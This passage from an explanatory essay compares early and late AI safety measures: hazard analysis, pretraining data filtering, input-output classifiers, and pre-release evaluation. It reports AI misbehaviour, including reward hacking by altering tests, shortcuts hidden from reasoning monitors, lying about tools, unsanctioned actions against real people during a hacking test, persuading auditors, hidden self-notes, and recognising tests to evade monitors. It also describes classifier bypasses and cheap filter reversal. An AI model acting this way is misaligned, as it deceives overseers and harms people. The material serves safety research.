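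A trial sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came closer to measuring real dangers. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how about 20 experts from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies applied STPA to real aircraft systems that had already been through the standard analyses. The organisers then compared the results with safety problems that had emerged in use but were unknown to the experts. Using STPA, the experts had found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked.

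The check against real events makes this the best evidence for STPA, but the report does not give the number of known problems the experts found or the number of false alarms they raised. Much of it summarises the participants' opinions, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. No similar group of experts spent the same time repeating the standard analysis, which might also have found something new.

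Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time on STPA for five months. Google judged that it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known earlier about the defects they found. If the engineers worked half-time, that is about five weeks of one person's work per incident, which would be a very good return. But Google made this judgement in hindsight, and knowing about a defect does not guarantee that anyone will fix it.

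STPA can also fail when talented, experienced engineers use it. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project whose engineers had spent years applying it to an important information system without getting the expected results. Thomas and Van Houdt say a team normally needs someone who has led large STPA projects, so a company trying it for the first time should probably expect weaker results than Google reported.

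None of these trials shows that finding more hazards on paper prevents more harm. Some of the extra hazards may never cause harm, and later tests might have caught others, as with the savings claimed for code inspection. To show that the method prevents harm, researchers would have to follow similar projects with and without it and compare the damage done in use.

### What the AI trials found

Mylius tried STPA on a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak secret code. In the sketch, the company uses other AI models to watch the agent and human auditors to check suspicious work.

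Mylius identified several ways these safeguards could fail. The security team might detect a leak but delay the shutdown, because research managers want the work finished and the team has no authority to overrule them. A bug might prevent the system from wiping the agent's memory between tasks, with no check that the wipe had worked. The agent might leave notes for itself in ordinary files, or persuade an auditor to approve suspicious work.

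Once someone has thought of persuasion and hidden notes, testers can check whether a model uses them. But no test of the model would show that the security staff lack authority. The company may not have needed STPA to discover this. Mylius chose the examples to illustrate the method, and accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same problems. The original sketch was not meant to be complete, and nobody compared STPA with an ordinary brainstorming session.

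Mylius also defends the time STPA takes by saying that defects become exponentially more expensive to fix later, but project records support this claim only weakly. The potential harm from a leak of this kind is a better reason to spend the time.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to a coding agent used internally by an imaginary leading AI company. They based the company on documents published by real developers and regulators.

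One method tried was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which looks for gaps in an early description of how a system will work. It found about 50 gaps in the documents analysed. For example, the documents named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could restrict it again. They described safeguards such as a list of permitted commands, but not who kept the list up to date. Real companies may have people in these roles without saying so publicly.

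STPA showed how an order to stop the agent could come too late, either because the company's procedures were slow or because the warning was delayed. The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to create danger. Carlucci and colleagues used it to describe four ways in which good safeguards could weaken:

- Under pressure to work faster, staff gradually relax several safeguards at once.
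- A new model arrives overnight, but the monitoring is still adjusted to the old one.
- The agent writes so much of the code and so many of the tests that its own work becomes the standard for judging what it does next.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before its code, so they check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

A model could do well on every evaluation even if the company had all four problems. The gradual relaxation of safeguards is especially worrying because it undermines the protection of having several barriers. If three barriers each independently miss 10% of dangerous changes, only 1 in 1,000 gets through. If the same pressure raises each figure to 30%, 27 in 1,000 get through. A company that reviewed one barrier at a time might see a tolerable decline in each and miss the much larger rise in overall risk.

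Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of these problems occur in practice, and they declined to rank the problems because they had no data on how likely or severe each one was. They acknowledged that other analysts could have drawn up a different list from the same documents. A developer can use their list as questions to ask about its own organisation, but the list does not show which problem to fix first.

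### Abilities that nobody can list in advance

All these methods start from a description of the system, but nobody can fully describe what a general-purpose model can do. The maker of a train door knows every way it can move, whereas the developer of a language model may learn months after release that users have found a new ability, and the next version may have others. If trained students miss most of the threats in an existing catalogue, a team will probably do even worse with threats that nobody has catalogued. This is a good reason to keep money for testing the actual model and monitoring how people use it.

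The company decides what the agent is allowed to do. It can limit the agent to 100 deletions without knowing how capable the agent is or why it might delete too much. It can also prepare a response before it knows the cause of a failure. For example, an engineer can be ready to stop the agent within a minute, whether the agent is following an attacker's instructions or repeating behaviour learned in training.

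Carlucci and colleagues turn this idea into a general requirement that safeguards always match the model's actual abilities. If the abilities outgrow the safeguards, the company must notice and either strengthen the safeguards or reduce what the model may do. Designers can write this rule without listing future abilities, but to follow it the company still needs later testing and monitoring to detect when the abilities have grown.

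Limiting a model's permissions has drawbacks and does not prevent every harm. An agent that has to ask before every deletion saves its users less time, so a company will be tempted to relax the rule. The limit also works only if the model cannot get around the software that enforces it. Some harms require no special permission, since a chatbot can explain how to make a poison just by answering a question. And the developer of an open-weight model cannot control what other people let their copies do. For these dangers, the most useful early decision may be what to leave out of the training data.

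## Training experiments on early and late safety measures

Before training begins, a developer can leave a subject out of the training data fairly cheaply. After that, it would have to train another model to do so. AI would therefore seem to have a far steeper delayed issue effect than the software project records show. Experiments on small models suggest that this is true for dangerous knowledge, but that a late correction to a model's general tendencies can work nearly as well as an early one.

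### Why a late fix can leave the cause in place

Suppose the coding agent has learned to pass failing tests by altering them. There is no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer has to train the model further and see whether its behaviour improves. If the agent then leaves the tests alone, it may have lost the habit, or it may still alter tests in situations unlike those in the new training.

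In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier research into fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In that research, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact, and that a little more training can bring them back. Rathi and Radford (2026) likewise argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

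### What each repair costs

A developer can make roughly four kinds of repair. The table gives the estimated computing cost of each for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training each model of this size took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The estimates assume a price of $4 an hour and a cost proportional to the amount of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

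| Repair | What changes | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation | Almost nothing |
| Input and output filter | A separate classifier that blocks dangerous requests and answers | A surcharge on every request, 23% in one early version |
| Fine-tuning or other further training | The model's parameters, using 1 to 4 billion tokens | $150 to $600 |
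| Retraining from scratch | The whole model, using 550 billion tokens | $80,000 |

Which measure is cheaper can depend on how much the model is used. A filter is quick to add, but if a company spends $1 million a month running its model, a filter that raises that by 23% costs $230,000 a month, more than retraining this small model. The figures exclude preparing examples and repeating safety tests.

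To stop the agent from altering tests, the company would probably first tell it not to, then block changes to test files, then train it on better examples. Changing the original training data and retraining would be a last resort, and many organisations could not do it. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) notes that this requires ample computing power and expertise, as well as access to the complete training system.

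Retraining costs between 130 and 550 times as much as the further training in the table. A developer faces a delayed issue effect of that size only if further training fails to fix the problem, so the most important experiments compare early and late measures against the same danger.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues made such a comparison by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on text with material related to biological weapons removed. Their filter searched every document for listed terms and sent those with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining data, to a small classifier that judged whether the content was dangerous. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed all of these documents.

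Filtering used less than 1% of the arithmetic that training required, but this somewhat understates the hardware time involved. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is about 14% of the chip time Tice and colleagues needed to train a model. However, a developer can reuse the filtered text for later models.

The late alternative was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. In ordinary tests the two methods did about equally well, and neither noticeably harmed the model's other abilities. The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to judge possible answers one at a time, while circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. These results alone would give a developer little reason to prefer the early measure.

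The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further. Training on Wikipedia articles with no dangerous content quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The researchers then trained the models directly on biology papers related to the removed material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times what the late safeguards withstood.

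Rathi and Radford found that removing individual tokens from the training data can work better than removing whole documents. A history article could lose one medical sentence and keep the rest. This matters because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from short quotations in English documents.

The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, since it exceeds the range of computation across the models, but token filtering worked better than document filtering at every model size. On two medical exams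 the filtered model scored around chance, while its results in other subjects hardly changed.

### How cheaply an attacker can undo the filter

The filter of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 10,000 steps of training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing it would still cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text.

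Researchers also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance took only $47 to $79 of computing. Recovery cost less for smaller models, about $1 for one with 150 million parameters and $15 for one with 650 million, at the same price per calculation.

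Averages also made the filter look more thorough than it was. In the 3-billion-parameter model, one family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the loss in the ability to predict viral sequences. When Maiwald and colleagues tested how well the model predicted the effects of mutations, its performance on some other viral families had barely fallen. A developer who removed a category of data and checked only the average could miss viruses that the model still handled well.

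Attackers may find data harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their research dataset and its test questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But once one person compiles and shares that material, others no longer face this obstacle. For an open-weight model, filtering is therefore best seen as a way to stop people who lack expertise or data, and it offers much less protection against a capable laboratory.

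### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. Given the passage, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. An agent that can search the web may find such passages itself.

This failure is less serious than it appears, because a person who can find the passage can read it without the model. A company that runs its own model might even benefit, since it could keep sensitive biology information out of the model and give only approved researchers access to it through a separate database.

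Unlike filtering, circuit breaking made models bad at using the dangerous passage but failed under further training. Combining the two improved resistance to several attacks, which is consistent with the model by Littlewood and colleagues. However, none of the defences withstood a combined attack, in which the researchers trained the model on related text and also supplied the passage.

### Teaching behaviour early or late

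Removing bad examples from training data works less well for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents cannot reproduce the facts. Tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help criminals do not depend on particular facts, and a model may need examples of bad behaviour in its training data to recognise and refuse it. They propose this hypothesis to reconcile their success with two 2025 studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate.

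The alternative is to add good examples. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2023 study by Korbak and colleagues, who used human preferences in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In models with about 100 million parameters, this led to less toxic output than fine-tuning did.

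Tice and colleagues tested whether the text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. They used other AI models to write millions of documents in which an AI faces a tempting choice, such as whether to deceive its developers. The AI behaves well in one version of the documents and badly in the other. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on ordinary text mixed with one of the two versions, which made up about 1% of the training data, and asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios.

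The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from its data reduced this to 31%, but adding the good examples reduced it to 9%. The good examples also reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks that the researchers had not used in writing the documents. Bad examples raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions and had no effect on the second.

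The team then varied when the model received the good examples. One model received them throughout pretraining. Another received them only in a short extra stage at the end, with a tenth as much of this material. Both then went through the same post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The first model chose the bad action 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. By the estimates in the table, the late stage would cost about $150 in computing, while starting again would cost $80,000. A developer who discovered this fault late would therefore lose very little by adding the late stage instead of starting again.

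The scenarios were simple, though, and many closely matched the documents. A model can learn which of two answers a well-behaved AI would give without behaving well during a long task. The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. They also reduced average scores on ordinary ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

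To study timing more closely, Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They used only safe text at first, then introduced three kinds of safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of training: harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusing harmful requests, and passages marked with a warning tag. They trained a fourth model on safe text only.

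The best time to start introducing the safety material depended on how the developer planned to use the model. With ordinary text generation, the models that received the material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the one that had seen only safe text was the least safe before post-training. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% gave the best results. With a method that drops candidate answers likely to lead to the warning tag, starting at the beginning of training was generally best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant.

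These results count against a simple rule that earlier is better. They don't isolate timing completely, because a model that started later also saw less safety material. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety material did not consistently make models safer. A developer who realises 60% of the way through training that the data needs safety examples can still add them to the remaining 240 billion tokens.

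### Classifiers that a developer can update

For a company that runs its own model, the strongest late measure may be to check the model's inputs and outputs without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system of this kind developed at Anthropic. The developer writes rules about what is harmful or acceptable, uses an AI model to generate examples from them, and trains classifiers on those examples. One classifier checks requests and another checks answers as the model writes them.

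When a new threat appears, staff can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model. A pretraining filter, by contrast, can cover only threats the developer knew about when training began.

The first system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports ways around it. An attacker could scatter a dangerous question through a long piece of computer code, or have the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words so that the answer looked harmless on its own. These disguises reduced the model's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in another, but an attacker might find a disguise that weakened the model less.

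Anthropic's researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with the request. This required more computation, so they put a less demanding classifier in front of it and sent on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while writing. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The table compares their version of the first system with its successors, setting the first system's computation at 100.

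| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with second classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the 23% overhead applied to the system in the first row, the last system would add only about 0.8%. It would also refuse 5 of every 10,000 ordinary requests, compared with 38 for the original system. These large improvements came within a year of release, without retraining the protected model.

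The evidence that the last system is harder to defeat is weaker. Paid attackers spent about 1,700 hours on it and made 198,000 attempts, but found only one serious weakness. If it were no stronger than the first system, they would be expected to find about 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a single method that got it to answer all eight test questions in detail. The attackers in the company's bounty programme had not found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

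Classifiers also work only on requests that pass through them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them, so early filtering has an advantage there, even though an attacker can overcome it easily. For the hosted coding agent, a company has less reason to spend heavily on early filtering if updated classifiers can catch the same requests.

### When training makes monitoring worse

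Effort at one stage can reduce what another stage finds. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally reaching this written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, as the coding agent does when it alters a test. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

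Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during training, measured by how often hacking-related words appeared. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same period. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

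If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, and the 26% rise in signs of hacking means 26% more shortcuts, then it took 126 at the end, 46 silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but the others would have fallen from 89 to 80, so a team that counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The model could improve its score under the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model write about shortcuts less, but it does not show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

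Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for accidents similar to Google's ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It also warns that a model trained on scenarios resembling its safety tests may get better at recognising tests, and that a model penalised only for the reward hacks its developer notices may learn hacks that are harder to notice.

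In the marginal return formula, these are losses in Δp, the chance that later work will find a danger. A week spent training away visible misbehaviour could have a negative return if it hides the remaining misbehaviour from the monitoring team, even though the model's test results improve. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some tests and monitoring signals out of training, and by checking the model's finished work as well as its explanations.

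### From small models to frontier models

With small models, a team can test causes directly by training two models that differ only in their data and comparing the results, which was not possible with the software project records. Few developers would pay to train several versions of a frontier model (one of the most capable available) just to compare safety measures. Even with 6.9-billion-parameter models, Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their training runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

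A series of small models can also reveal a trend. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as language models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for protein models. It is less clear whether filtering also becomes harder to undo. Maiwald and colleagues needed a growing fraction of the original training data to restore larger models, which contradicts what Rathi and Radford found for language models. It would be risky to assume from these results that a filter on a frontier model would be hard to undo.

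The experiments provide less evidence about dangers that require advanced abilities. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model that answered only about 50% of the questions in a standard biological-weapons test correctly, while always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore used stricter questions that are harder to guess, but the model still had limited knowledge for a filter to remove. A much stronger model might work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter left in.

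The models that Tice and colleagues trained could not carry out long tasks with tools, so the researchers could measure which action a model picked but not whether it would pursue a harmful plan. The models' post-training was also simpler than what leading developers use. It left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. That stage could strengthen or erase what a model learned earlier, and it may be when the coding agent acquires its habit of altering tests.

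A developer can use small models to reject measures that don't work and to decide which data to filter before an expensive training run. But only tests on the frontier model itself can show whether it has inferred the knowledge that was filtered out, and by then the developer has already paid for the training.

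## How well evaluations before release predict behaviour in use

Some developers of frontier models have said in advance how test results will affect their decision to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which a developer names the abilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. The developer then tests for those abilities and uses the results in its decisions about developing or deploying the model.

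### The case for a gate at release

A company's last chance to stop a product without harming its users is just before release. If testers discover then that a coding agent leaks passwords, the company can repair the fault before any customer's password is exposed, though it loses some sales in the meantime. Evaluation before release matters even more for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it afterwards.

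Testing can still harm other people if the agent can reach the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test. This risk is a reason to test more carefully rather than to test less, because a company can largely prevent such harm by cutting off internet access.

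A test is also easy to repeat. The company can run last year's agent and this year's agent on the same 500 tasks and see which misbehaves more. Customer complaints are a poorer basis for comparison, because the two agents will have had different customers doing different work.

Outsiders can also repeat the tests if the company gives them access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that the public should not have to rely on AI companies checking their own work, and that independent auditors should use confidential information to verify safety claims. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it and people find new uses for the model.

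These advantages matter little if behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use poorly. The first difficulty is the number of tests.

### How many clean trials a rare failure requires

Suppose the coding agent fails in a fraction *p* of sessions, and each session is independent of the others. The chance that *n* test sessions all go well is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*).

If no test fails, the company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives

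*n* = ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3/*p*.

The company therefore needs three million clean trials to rule out a failure rate above one in a million. The table shows how many failures a month could still occur after different numbers of clean trials, for an agent that customers use ten million times a month.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 60,000 |
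| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

A single failure during testing raises the number of trials required from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. If the company retrains the model in response, it should strictly restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

Engineers faced this limit long before modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered systems such as aircraft controls, which may need a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour. By the 3/*p* rule, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular workaround of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates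 together. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that would take just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if a system has run for some time without failing, and there is no other strong evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running equally long again without failing. After three million test sessions without a failure, the coding agent would have roughly a 50% chance of failing within its first nine days of public use.

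For very rare failures, most of the confidence has to come from something other than counting failures in tests, such as a computer-checked proof that the software around the agent blocks a dangerous command.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The 3/*p* rule counts all trials without a failure equally, even though some came close to failing. A model might refuse one dangerous request every time and another only 999 times in 1,000, but a tester who tries each request once will probably see two refusals.

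*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that testers have not yet seen. It measures an "elicitation probability" for each prompt, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour, and then examines how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts makes the coding agent leak a password once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 prompts does so once in 1,000. If *q* is the probability for the worst prompt, −ln *q* has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. The method assumes that it will keep falling by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For 100,000 prompts, this gives

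−ln *q* = 6.9 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 3.9,

so *q* is about 2%. A company that had tested only 1,000 prompts, and might have seen no leaks at all, could expect some customer's prompt to cause a leak about one time in 50. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten highest probabilities instead of relying on two.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using an AI model to generate 100,000 requests for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked those forecasts against separate samples of 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for two Claude models and for the versions of those models before assistant training.

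The method used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst request were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Errors of that size may be harmless when the true risk is minute, but a developer would not know in advance which forecasts were that far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

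For a company with only a thousand test prompts, a forecast that is usually within a factor of ten is a big improvement on "no failures found". But both samples came from the same AI model following the same instructions, so the experiment could not show what happens when real users' prompts differ from the test set. It also assumed that attackers do not learn from refusals. To save computing power, most of the experiments measured how likely the tested model was to produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is a rough measure of whether it would give useful help.

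### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can test a new model on real conversations, which are better material than invented prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI took conversations between ChatGPT users and an existing model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI used the share of bad replies to forecast how the model would behave in use. After release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model.

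The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software or OpenAI's own coding agent. The results therefore apply mainly to ordinary chat, where a model has fewer ways to do damage.

GPT-5.4 is the best test because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real results. But they had revised the method after the model's release, so they did not make the final forecasts entirely in advance. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

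| Misbehaviour | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
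| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the forecast from replayed conversations matched this increase almost exactly. Across three releases, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, and almost any sensible forecast would get their rough order right.

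A forecast that nothing will change is a harder standard to beat. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their replay method would beat it, but replay was slightly worse on average by their chosen measure, although it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It was also closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But selecting those categories afterwards puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, and a developer cannot know beforehand which categories they will be.

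The replays were more clearly useful than one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three releases, a type of forbidden content became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremist content. No model in the series failed the test for such content, so all of them would have passed a gate that relied on it, yet the rate in real use rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. This weakens the argument that test scores make models easy to compare, at least for tests made up of prompts chosen for their difficulty.

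### What the replays missed

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The company predicted from the replays that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. The forecast rate was 170 cases per ten million replies, and the actual rate was about 3,500, or 21 times as high.

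Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Five is a small number, but a developer using this method should probably trust a reassuring forecast less than a worrying one.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. The large errors remained when they had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations, which meant the users' messages were no longer out of date. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since corrected one of the differences, so forecasts for later models should show whether they are right.

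Williams and colleagues also found that replaying past conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. This suggests that the method can uncover a kind of misbehaviour nobody was looking for, but this is a single example, found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. They suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting the estimate for the uneven sample. That would not help with dangers that arise only when a model gets a tool that no past conversation includes.

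### Coding agents and outside evaluators

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the right response to a command depends on the state of the files and servers at the time. A developer can't run the unreleased agent on the live systems instead, because the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict.

OpenAI tried using another AI model to simulate the computer. The team replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with the simulator generating the result of each command. To make the results more realistic, the team gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to identify the real one. When the simulator had none of these aids, the third model mistook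 the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Simulation is promising for the company with the coding agent, which could test the agent on thousands of its customers' past jobs without risking their files. But a simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rate. If the simulated server always returned an error when the agent tried a stolen password, the test would not show what the agent would do after getting in.

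Outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the chat study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from the public data correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders can use public data to check a company's claims roughly, but they would need the company's own data to contest a claim that a rate of misbehaviour had fallen by a third.

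### Models that recognise tests

Another advantage of real conversations is that they are harder for models to recognise as tests than invented ones. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete sessions to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its behaviour. They also searched it for "metagaming", reasoning about how the model's overseers or graders will judge it. The table includes two sets of alignment tests and SWE-Bench, a public programming test.

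| Source of the session | Another copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions a test of its behaviour | Reasoning includes metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column shows that the model can tell tests from real use when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It does not show that the model thinks about this while working. The other columns come closer to showing this, but they may miss many cases because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. In the training run that Google described, a penalty on written reasoning was enough to make a model mention its shortcuts less.

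Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The problem may be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

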